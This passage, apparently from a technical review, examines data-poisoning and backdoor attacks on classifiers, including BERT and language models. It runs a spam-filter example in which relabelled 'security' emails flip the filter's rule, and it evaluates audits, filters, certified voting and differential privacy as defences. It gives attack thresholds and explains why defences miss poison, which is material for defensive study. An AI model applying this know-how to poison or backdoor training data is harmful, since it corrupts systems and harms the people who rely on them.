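Looking at groups separately does not help against a planted trigger, which ordinary test data do not contain.

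### The cost of checking many groups

Suppose the company checks 1,000 words, each of which appears in ten test emails, and investigates any word with four or more mistakes. If the filter is sound and its error rate is 10% in every group, about 13 words will reach that limit by chance. Raising the limit to seven mistakes reduces the risk of any false alarm to about 1%. The company would still catch the "security" attack 99% of the time. But it would catch only 17% of attacks that raised a group's error rate to 50%, and many of the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues did no more damage than that.

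A company that can tolerate some false alarms can instead limit the share of flagged groups that are false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of *m* groups, the auditor calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result this poor, and sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th probability is at most *kα*/*m*, and flags the first *k* groups. On average, at most a fraction *α* of the flagged groups are false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the same standard with *α* = 10% and argues that false flags do less harm than false assurances that a group is well served.

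The guarantee in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* assumes that the groups don't overlap and are not vanishingly small. Neither assumption suits this problem, since every email contains many words, which makes groups defined by words overlap, and an attacker prefers a small group. The simulations in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) are also easier than the spam case, because they divide 1,000 observations among 26 separate groups, or about 38 per group.

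A list of single words would also miss a rule about two words together. Ten thousand words form about 50 million pairs, and most of those pairs would never appear in a test set of 10,000 emails.

### Searching for groups nobody listed

Error-slice discovery searches for groups on which a model makes unusually many mistakes, without a predefined list of groups to check. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a group as one whose error exceeds the overall error by a set amount and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. The search needs separate validation data because deep networks make very few mistakes on their training data.

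The validation data must also be free of poison, so the company cannot simply set aside part of the collected emails. In the "security" example, 91 of the collected emails containing the word are labelled "spam" and 90 are labelled "legitimate". If the company tests its filter on emails drawn from this collection, the answer "spam" appears correct for about 50% of those containing the word, although it is correct for only 10% of the genuine ones. With 300 poisoned emails instead of 81, it would appear correct for 78%. An attacker who adds more poison than necessary therefore makes the damage harder to see in a contaminated test set.

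A search through many combinations will also find some groups that look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists several groups that a search program found in tests of language models, including a combination of three attributes with an error rate of 95%. It treats these groups as unconfirmed. For a word that appears in one email per thousand, confirming a result on ten new examples means collecting about 10,000 more emails or searching specifically for the word. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that there is no standard way to evaluate these search methods, so it is hard to know how often they would find a poisoned group.

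Even a confirmed result does not prove an attack, because some groups are difficult for a clean model too. Jagielski and colleagues suggest testing on a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, but point out that the developer would have to know which groups an attacker might choose.

### What filters look for

A filter tries to remove the poisoned examples before the final training, whereas input noise and weight decay weaken every pattern that has little support. One early filter for spam data, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), rejects training messages that noticeably reduce accuracy when a model learns from them. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), RONI completely blocked the attack that used messages full of ordinary words, but attacks focused on particular emails remained hard to stop. The review attributes this to the focused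 attacker's additional knowledge. Focused attacks are probably also hard to stop because RONI relies on accuracy, which hardly changes when a message affects only a few emails.

Later filters look for examples that are unusual in some other way, but clean examples from a rare group can be unusual in the same ways.

| Filter | What it removes | Honest data that can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM and ILTM | Examples with a high loss | Real exceptions, such as genuine spam that contains "security" |
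| SEVER | Examples whose gradients bias the training in a shared direction | A small group that needs a rule of its own |
| Activation clustering | The smaller of two clusters in each class, based on the network's last layer | A rare natural subtype of the class |
| Spectral signatures | Outliers in the network's internal representation | A rare natural subtype of the class |

TRIM, for example, trains a model on all the data, removes the *m* examples with the highest loss and trains again on the rest. It then recalculates the loss of every example, including the removed ones, and repeats the process until its selection stops changing. (ILTM is equivalent for the models discussed here.)

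If the attacker adds only 50 emails to the "security" group, too few to reach the flip threshold, the filter still classifies emails with the word as legitimate, and all 50 have a high loss. The ten genuine spam emails with the word also have a high loss, so TRIM cannot distinguish them from the poisoned ones. With 81 poisoned emails, the filter classifies emails with the word as spam, so the poisoned emails have a low loss and the 90 legitimate ones have a high loss. TRIM would then remove legitimate emails and strengthen the false rule.

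Jagielski and colleagues show this failure in an artificial dataset with three groups of 20 examples. They added 30 poisoned examples to one group and trained a logistic regression model. The poison biased the model towards the wrong label, TRIM misidentified the real examples as poisoned, and the second model was worse than the first. SEVER failed in a similar way.

### How the filters fared against attacks on natural groups

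On real data, TRIM and SEVER did better than this example suggests. Jagielski and colleagues tested them on UTKFace, retraining only the last layer of the network, and gave both filters the exact number of poisoned photographs. The table shows target damage in percentage points for four of the most damaged groups at each amount of poison. As before, α is the number of poisoned examples per clean example in the group.

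| α | Group | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | −7 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 26 | 16 | 21 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

Jagielski and colleagues emphasise how inconsistent these results are, and a developer could not rely on either filter to protect a particular group. But TRIM reduced the damage in nine of the twelve cases and SEVER in eleven. At α = 2, average damage fell from 33 points to 12 with TRIM and to 17.5 with SEVER. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, since the researchers again picked groups where the damage without a filter was highest. A developer would also have to guess the number of poisoned examples.

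On the IMDB film reviews, TRIM did not reduce the damage when only BERT's last layers were retrained, and reduced it by just about 8% when the whole model was retrained.

The filters designed for backdoors were less useful. Jagielski and colleagues tested them on the most damaged group in each dataset.

| Data and filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
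|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Spectral signatures did no better on IMDB than removing 15% of the reviews at random, which would find about 15% of the poison. Activation clustering found every poisoned photograph in UTKFace, but it discarded about 1,800 photographs to remove a few dozen poisoned ones. The model lost so much good data that the group's error hardly fell, and the error on all other photographs rose by 3.8 points. A filter's detection rate is therefore of little use without a count of the honest examples it removes.

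### Why every filter needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that these failures reflect a general problem, which is that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They created a backdoor in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto some pictures of cats. The labels stayed correct and the pictures plausible, but adding a hat to a picture of another animal then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found a backdoor that no attacker had planted in a model trained on the original data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish made that model answer "tennis ball".

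Existing defences assume, for example, that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, that the trigger is small, or that the poison does not help the model on clean data. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to violate it. Some defences with formal guarantees assume that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because models also need features found in few examples.

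Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples with feature *φ* when the training set contains exactly *k* other examples with that feature. The output is the margin by which the model favours an example's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

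A successful backdoor must raise this output from a low value to a high one, so at some point adding one more poisoned example has a large effect. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a filter would not necessarily remove the weaker feature first.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. By comparing the networks, they estimated how much each training image raised or lowered the margin on every other image. Images with the same trigger raise each other's margins, so the algorithm looks for a set of images that affect one another the most, relative to the effect of images outside the set. Because an exact search would take too long, the algorithm runs an approximate search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several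 set sizes, then removes the images that appear in the results most often, usually the top 10%.

The new filtering method was tested against eight backdoor attacks. Filtering raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered clean accuracy from about 87% to the same range. Activation clustering left accuracy on triggered images below 20% in three of the four attacks with changed labels. ISPL, an earlier method which assumes that poison does not help on clean data, did better than the new method in six of the eight attacks, but much worse in one clean-label attack, where it reached 71% and the new method reached 85%.

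In one experiment, the strength assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so each random half of the data contained more than 1,200 poisoned images, and adding one more made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random subsets containing 30% of the data. They could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a developer would not know this.

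### Whether strength reveals a false rule about a natural feature

The experiments used planted triggers, and the assumption fits less well when the attack teaches a false rule about a natural word. Legitimate rare features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional picture rapidly improves accuracy on that breed. A search for strong features would therefore also tend to flag legitimate examples that the model needs.

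In the "security" example, the poisoned group has almost equal numbers of both labels. Adding an email with the word raises the margin on the group's emails with the same label and lowers it on the rest, so the word's average strength is close to zero. The search could still find the 91 spam emails, because they support one another. But the 90 legitimate emails support one another almost equally well, so strength alone would not show which set came from the attacker.

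Some attacks also need only a weak effect. An attacker who uses confidence scores to infer how common a property is can succeed without changing any label, and such a slight correlation may not stand out among the natural features in the data.

Another recent method assumes that the poisoned examples are unlike anything else the model should recognise. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) considers an attacker who teaches a classifier to accept a new class of inputs as members of a known class, for instance to get past an access-control system. The paper's detector needs only the finished model. It searches for an input whose internal representation matches none of the known classes but that the model still classifies confidently. Relabelled "security" emails would probably escape such a detector, since they are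 ordinary emails.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples

A developer who has already found some poisoned examples can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, do this with 22 verified images from CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset turns every image into a list of numbers, which SAGE uses to measure the similarity between images. For each unverified image *i*, SAGE calculates

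$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

where *j* runs over the verified images and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant *τ* determines how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. It fits no new model to the 22 images, which would be too few for that.

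Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on clean-label image attacks. Against three attacks on single CIFAR-10 images, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and kept the attacker's success rate at or below 5%. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total. In one of these tests, EPIC, a rival method, also reduced the success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images, of which only about 60 were poisoned.

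SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It reduced the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91% to 13%, but reduced that of one version of Wicked Oddities, which poisons atypical images, only from 94% to 46%. The rival method FLARE reduced success rates to 10% or less in all four backdoor tests, but the resulting models classified only about half of the clean images correctly.

SAGE's results depended heavily on the choice of verified clean examples. When Han and colleagues took them evenly from all classes, SAGE needed only two verified poisoned images to find most of the others, and it wrongly removed about 200 clean images. When they picked the clean examples at random, SAGE needed about five verified poisoned images and wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean ones. If poor representation in the verified set can harm a whole class, it is likely to harm a rare group within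 a class more.

Finding verified examples of a rare group takes much more work than a reader might expect from the number 22. The poisoned spam data contain 81 poisoned emails among 100,081. A reviewer who reads emails at random would need to read about 2,500 on average to find two of them, and about 20,000 to find two genuine spam emails with the word "security". Searching for the word leaves 181 emails to read, but a developer who already suspects the word can correct those labels by hand and doesn't need SAGE.

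Reviewers can also make mistakes. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels. Mislabelled emails should be easier to recognise when a reviewer reads them.

SAGE is also limited against attacks that change labels, because its score depends on the input and not the label. If an attacker relabels genuine emails about security, SAGE would give them the same or nearly the same scores as correctly labeled emails on that subject, and would tend to keep both or remove both. Removing the whole group would stop this attack, because the email filter would then treat "security" emails like other mail, most of which is legitimate. But removal would do harm if the rare group were a real exception, such as a type of fraud identifiable only by one unusual word.

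Deep k-NN, which Han and colleagues compared with SAGE, does use the labels. It flags an example if its label differs from the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours. With a large *k*, most neighbours of a "security" email would be ordinary legitimate mail, so the method would probably flag all 91 spam emails with the word, including the ten genuine ones. With a *k* smaller than the group of "security" emails, the poisoned emails could outnumber the unpoisoned ones among the neighbours and so avoid being flagged.

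### Honest data that filters remove

Filters can damage rare groups even without an attack. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter meant to protect privacy on ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colour usually goes with their class. The filter removed digits with the unusual colour more often than the others and reduced accuracy on them more. To find out why, the researchers measured how much training without the filter revealed about a single inserted example. The measure was 1.145 for an example from a minority group and 0.043 for one from a majority group. A model tends to memorise rare examples, so a filter that prevents memorisation is likely to remove them first.

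Text-quality filters have a similar bias, although they aren't designed to detect poison. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites research on web text in which filtering removed different shares of pages depending on topic and geographic region.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends measuring a filter's false alarms separately within harmless groups. A filter that removes only 1% of all honest emails could still remove every email in a group that makes up 1% of them. The developer would then have no honest examples from that group to counteract poison that the filter missed. In the "security" example, a filter that removed half of the 90 legitimate emails and none of the spam would reduce the number of poisoned emails an attacker needs from 81 to 36.

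### Limiting what each source can contribute

Developers can also use records of where each example came from. If a company accepted at most five training emails from any account, an attacker would need 17 accounts to submit 81 poisoned emails. That is an obstacle for some attackers, but a small one for anyone who can create accounts automatically. The limit would help little with the pooled spam filter, because every partner has to contribute thousands of emails.

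Source records could help more if the developer used them to check whether each link between a word and a label holds across sources. If one account supplied 81 of the 91 spam emails that contain "security", the link between that word and the spam label depends almost entirely on that account. A developer could search for such links automatically, without deciding in advance which words to suspect. The search would raise false alarms, since one department may legitimately send nearly all the emails on a subject. It could also miss poison that an attacker spread over many accounts. None of the experiments described here measures how well this comparison would work.

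Knowing the source of data is not enough if someone else can take it over. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M, a dataset that lists the web addresses of about 400 million images. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains. The addresses would have stayed the same, so a developer would need a digital fingerprint of each image from when the dataset's creators collected it to detect any replaced images.

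Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoning of language models survives data-level defences. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of both the dataset and the finished model.

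## What can be proved about protection

A proof about a defence covers every attack that meets the proof's assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas experiments only test the defence against attacks someone has tried.

### Learners that decide from local data

Jagielski and colleagues prove that a learner can't protect its smallest group if it chooses each group's label using only the labels within that group. In their model, inputs fall into *k* groups that don't overlap, and the learner can tell which group an input belongs to. It doesn't know in advance how common each group is or which label is most common in it. It gives each group the single label that causes the fewest mistakes on that group's training examples. They call such a learner locally dependent, because examples from other groups don't affect its choice.

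The attacker finds the group with the fewest training examples, copies all of them and reverses the labels on the copies. The group then has the same number of examples with each label. The dataset would look the same if the reversed labels were genuine and the original ones poisoned, so the learner cannot determine from the data which labels to trust. The smallest of *k* groups holds at most *n*/*k* of the *n* clean examples, so the attack needs at most *n*/*k* copies, plus one more poisoned example to break the tie and make the flip certain. Against the 100 "security" emails, this attack would use 100 copies. The flip threshold is lower, at 81, because ten of the copies are of spam emails and get relabeled as legitimate, which works against the attack.

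When groups differ in size, the attacker often needs far fewer than *n*/*k* poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues show that if the rarest group has prevalence *α*, fewer than 2*αn* are very likely to be enough. In their example, with 1,000 training examples, five groups and *α* = 1%, the attacker needs 20 poisoned examples instead of 200, and they calculate a 99.3% probability that 20 are enough. The standard form of the inequality they use guarantees only 96.4%, but a direct calculation gives about 99.8%, so the example holds.

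A nearest-neighbour classifier is an example of local dependence. Suppose a filter gives each new email the most common label among the 15 most similar training emails. If 20 legitimate emails on an unusual topic resemble one another much more than they resemble other mail, all 15 neighbours of a new email on that topic come from those 20, and the other 99,980 training emails do not affect its label. An attacker who adds 60 similar emails labelled "spam" supplies three quarters of the possible neighbours, so about 11 of the 15 will typically be poisoned.

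Besides nearest neighbours, the theorem covers mixture models, linear models with many more weights than training examples, and certain shallow, wide neural networks. For other neural networks, Jagielski and colleagues have only experimental evidence that they behave this way. Their results depart from the theorem, since no group fell to zero accuracy even with two poisoned examples for every clean one. The theorem also doesn't cover linear models with few features, such as those Rose and colleagues attacked, because these models are not locally dependent. It doesn't cover defences that involve people either, because someone who reads the emails has information that the labels lack and can break the tie.

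### Why accurate learners fit single examples

A developer could try to resist such attacks by training a model that ignores small numbers of unusual examples. Feldman (2019) proves in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this reduces accuracy when the data have a long tail, meaning many rare groups that together make up a substantial share of all inputs. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles and against many backgrounds, and most combinations are rare.

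A training set of *n* examples from such data contains many groups that appear only once. Some of these groups each make up roughly 1/*n* of all inputs, so they are worth getting right. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever recur. A learner can't tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so to fit all the useful single examples it has to fit the useless ones too.

Feldman calculates the cost of not fitting them. Let *τ*₁ be the expected prevalence of a group, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. In the simplest version of his model,

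$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong}]$$

For example, Feldman takes 50,000 training examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the *i*th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Then *τ*₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of those examples gets 90% of them wrong. This raises its error by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

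Not fitting an example does less harm when some labels are wrong, but it still does some, provided that the observed label is more likely to be right than any other. A learner therefore has to fit some mislabelled examples too. If a group has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and fitting a wrong label may do harm.

Real emails are seldom identical, so the argument also requires that a model's answer for one training example carries over to the rest of its group. Feldman calls this coupling. He shows that nearest-neighbour classifiers have it when groups form tight clusters, and that some linear classifiers have it when there are many more features than examples. Coupling makes a single genuine example of a rare group valuable, but it also spreads the error from a false one. If the clean data contain no example of the group, a single poisoned one may decide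 the label for all its members.

Feldman's calculation assumes that most rare examples are labeled honestly. An attacker who concentrates on certain rare groups can make that false for those groups, so that fitting their examples no longer improves accuracy. To avoid fitting those groups, the developer would have to know which ones the attacker chose, and a single example is no better evidence of that than of how common its group is.

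It is uncertain how well the theory describes ordinary datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and language as support but says it is unclear whether the theoretical results extend to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features. If so, a developer who suppresses memorisation loses more than Feldman's formula accounts for.

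### Spare capacity for a trigger

A model needs a different kind of capacity to learn planted triggers, because clean data never contain them. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines the memorisation capacity of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a model could label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data. Feldman uses "memorisation" for individual training labels, whereas this capacity concerns inputs outside the clean distribution.

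Manoj and Blum study a learner that picks a rule with the fewest training mistakes, from a class that includes a perfect rule for the clean data. The attacker adds examples with a trigger and changed labels, as in BadNets. Manoj and Blum prove that some trigger works if the memorisation capacity for triggered inputs is at least one. If the capacity is zero, no trigger attack can meet the paper's definition of success. The number of poisoned examples needed for a successful attack depends on the complexity of the model class and the attacker's target success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later observed a similar pattern in language models, although the theorem's conditions don't describe those models.

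A linear spam filter can have a lot of spare capacity. Suppose it has a weight for each of 10,000 words, and clean mail uses only 9,000 of those words. The other 1,000 weights can take any value without changing the filter's answer for any clean email, so the capacity is at least 1,000. In general, the capacity is at least *d* − *s* when the inputs have *d* dimensions and the clean data occupy only *s* of them. If *d* is large enough compared with *s*, even a random direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like.

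The capacity is zero for a linear classifier whose boundary must pass through a fixed point, if clean inputs occur in every part of a convex region around that point. Any change to the boundary then misclassifies the clean inputs in a wedge of that region.

Zero capacity rules out only attacks that leave the answers on clean data unchanged. In the second example, an attacker could still tilt the boundary slightly and cause errors on a thin wedge of genuine inputs. A false rule about a natural word likewise changes the answers for a few clean emails. A developer who removed all the unused words from the filter would block triggers made from those words, but "security" would remain just as easy to corrupt.

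### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also ask whether a training method could resist triggers without first finding the poisoned examples. They call a classifier robust if it stays accurate when someone adds any trigger from a known set. If poison makes up at most a third of the data, it is possible to train a robust classifier on filtered data, provided the filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set that some classifier can fit robustly.

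Conversely, if a training method produces a robust classifier even when a share 2*α* of the data is corrupted, a developer can turn that method into a filter. This holds when the actual corrupted share is at most *α* and *α* is no more than a sixth. Developers therefore can't avoid the filtering problem by inventing a more tolerant training method, because any method that succeeded would also solve that problem.

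Both results assume that the developer knows the set of possible triggers, for instance all image changes below a certain size. They also assume that robust accuracy on the training data carries over to new data, which standard theory doesn't establish for large neural networks. Both bound only the average error over all inputs, which can be low even when the model fails completely on a rare group.

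Under the same assumptions, a developer can detect some attacks from the training loss. A model that must give one answer for an image and all its permitted variations cannot also fit many mislabeled images that contain the trigger. In a test by Manoj and Blum on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

### Voting among separately trained models

Unlike an average, a certificate for an individual input guarantees that the model's answer for that input will not change if the training set is altered by up to a stated number of changes, whatever they are. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such certificates by dividing the training set into *k* parts and training a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding one example never moves another. The models then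 vote on each new input.

A poisoned example enters only one part and can change at most one vote. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class *c*. The certificate is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the term **1**{…} accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. If 150 of 250 models vote "legitimate" and 100 vote "spam", each changed vote narrows the gap of 50 by two. After 25 insertions the vote could be tied at 125 each, so the certificate is 25 if ties favour "legitimate" and 24 if they don't. The attacker may know everything about the data and the models. A deletion counts the same as an insertion, and altering an existing example counts as two changes because the altered version may land in a different part.

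The table shows the clean accuracy of the vote and the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images provably withstand.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

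A certificate can never exceed *k*/2, so large certificates require many models, which leaves less training data for each. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each one trains on about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time on its own. Their combined vote is more accurate than the individual models but still much less accurate than one network trained on all the data.

Levine and Feizi get much larger certificates when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the inputs without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the predictions for half of the test images are certified against 392 changed labels, and clean accuracy is 89.0%. This guarantee would suit a spam filter whose users deliberately report genuine mail as spam, but it does not cover an attacker who submits new emails.

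The certificates may understate how well a group is protected, because they allow the attacker to choose different poison for each test input. An attacker who wants to corrupt a whole group has to use the same poison for all its members. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting among models that learn from as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best protection any method could provide.

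### Rare groups in a divided training set

Dividing the data has a mixed effect on rare groups. Suppose the company with 100 "security" emails trains 250 models. The chance that a given model receives none of the 100 is (249/250)<sup>100</sup>, or 67%, so about 167 models train on no emails containing the word. These models classify "security" emails by their other words, probably as legitimate, since most mail is. The attacker's 81 poisoned emails reach only about 69 models, too few for a majority. Voting would stop this attack because the right answer for the group is the same as for most other mail.

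The vote would fail if the 100 emails were instead an exception, such as a fraud that can be recognised only by one unusual word. About 83 models would have been trained on an example and 167 would not, so the vote would let the fraud through by 167 to 83 even without an attack. The certificate would then guarantee only that up to 42 changes to the training data would not alter this wrong answer.

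Using fewer models helps only up to a point. The assignment formula ignores which examples belong to the group, so it spreads them unevenly. With 60 models, about 49 receive at least one example and 11 receive none. If one example is enough to teach a model the exception, this gives a certificate of about 18 changes, which is close to the best result for any number of models. By comparison, 100 models with exactly one example each would all vote correctly, and the answer would withstand about 50 changes. If each model needed several examples, the certificate would be smaller than 18.

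### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect a trained model. It was designed to protect the people in a dataset, but the same limit applies to an attacker's examples. The training algorithm must be random, usually because the developer adds noise to each training step. It is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *E* of possible models,

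$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in E]$$

If an attacker contributes *m* examples, applying the definition *m* times gives a factor of $e^{m\varepsilon}$. The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially with *m*, but doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Many practical versions also allow a small probability of failure, which grows with *m*.

Suppose that differentially private training on clean data produces a filter that blocks a certain "security" email with a probability of 1%. With *ε* = 0.1, one poisoned email can raise this probability to at most 1.1%, ten to at most 2.7%, and 39 to at most 49%. With 47 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attack. With *ε* = 1, this happens with only five. Differential privacy can therefore exclude only attacks that use few examples, so any protection it gives is limited to the rarest properties.

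The bound limits the influence of honest examples as much as that of poisoned ones. With *ε* = 0.1, if a filter has a 1% chance of blocking a new kind of fraud, 39 genuine examples can raise that chance to at most 49%. Feldman proves more generally that a differentially private learner with a moderate *ε* can't memorise individual labels, so it loses accuracy on long-tailed data. He uses this to explain why rare groups lose more accuracy than common ones in experiments. In one set of results he cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

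### Whether differential privacy hides a prevalence

Chase and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not mitigate property inference, because it protects individual records and a prevalence belongs to the dataset as a whole. The bound for groups of examples makes it possible to check this. Raising the share of negative emails from 5% to 10% in a set of 2,000 means changing 100 emails, while the attacker's poison stays the same. With *ε* = 0.1, the probability of any outcome can then differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. An attacker who has to choose between two equally likely prevalences can be right with a probability of at most

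$$\frac{e^{m\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{m\varepsilon}}$$

where *m* is now the number of emails that differ. Here that is 99.995%, so the guarantee allows nearly perfect inference.

To hold the attacker to 75%, the developer would need an *ε* of about 0.011. With that *ε*, a hundred genuine examples of a new fraud could at most triple the filter's chance of recognising it, from 1% to 3%, so hiding the prevalence this well would leave the filter hardly able to learn from a group of that size.

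The argument doesn't always hold for very small counts. Chaudhari and colleagues' attack could distinguish a dataset with no protective-service workers from one with about a dozen, with 95% accuracy. With *ε* = 0.1 and a difference of 12 records, no attack could exceed 77% accuracy. With *ε* = 1, the limit is above 99.99%, which offers no practical protection.

Private training may weaken property inference in practice, because the added noise makes a model follow the label frequencies less closely, particularly in small groups. But the formal privacy guarantee still permits this kind of leak, so a developer can't rely on the guarantee to prevent it.

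### Detection with a statistical guarantee

A developer can also try to prove that poisoning will be detected. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. The test pairs a given input with each possible label and measures how unusual each pair is compared with the examples in each dataset. A label is plausible under a dataset if more than a chosen share *ε* of the examples are at least as unusual. (This *ε* is unrelated to the privacy parameter.) The test flags the input if no label is plausible under both datasets.

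The guarantee depends on how the paper defines an effective attack. The attacker's label must be implausible under the clean data and the only plausible one under the poisoned data, so the two sets of plausible labels can't overlap. If two datasets are independent and the order of their examples carries no information, the probability that their sets don't overlap is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)², or 9.75% for *ε* = 0.05. An effective attack therefore regularly produces an event that would otherwise be rare. The proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power, and the test runs quickly.

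In experiments with small patches on CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs, Esfandiari and colleagues report error rates close to those of the best existing detector. Against the Witches' Brew attack, which leaves the labels correct, the test missed 9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. All these experiments used a known clean training set for comparison, which a developer who has always collected data from strangers may not have.

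The theorem covers attackers who alter existing examples. Esfandiari and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that add examples to force a spurious correlation, which include the attack on the word "security". They say their framework can detect such attacks but lacks the simple measure of attack success that the guarantee requires.

A barely successful attack on "security" would fall outside the guarantee for another reason. A model whose confidence matches the label frequencies would assign both labels about equal confidence, so the attacker's label would not be the only plausible one. More poison could make it the only plausible label and so meet the definition. Even then, an alarm would show only that the two datasets support different answers. A new kind of fraud, honestly labelled "spam" in the recent data and absent from the older data, could set off the same alarm.
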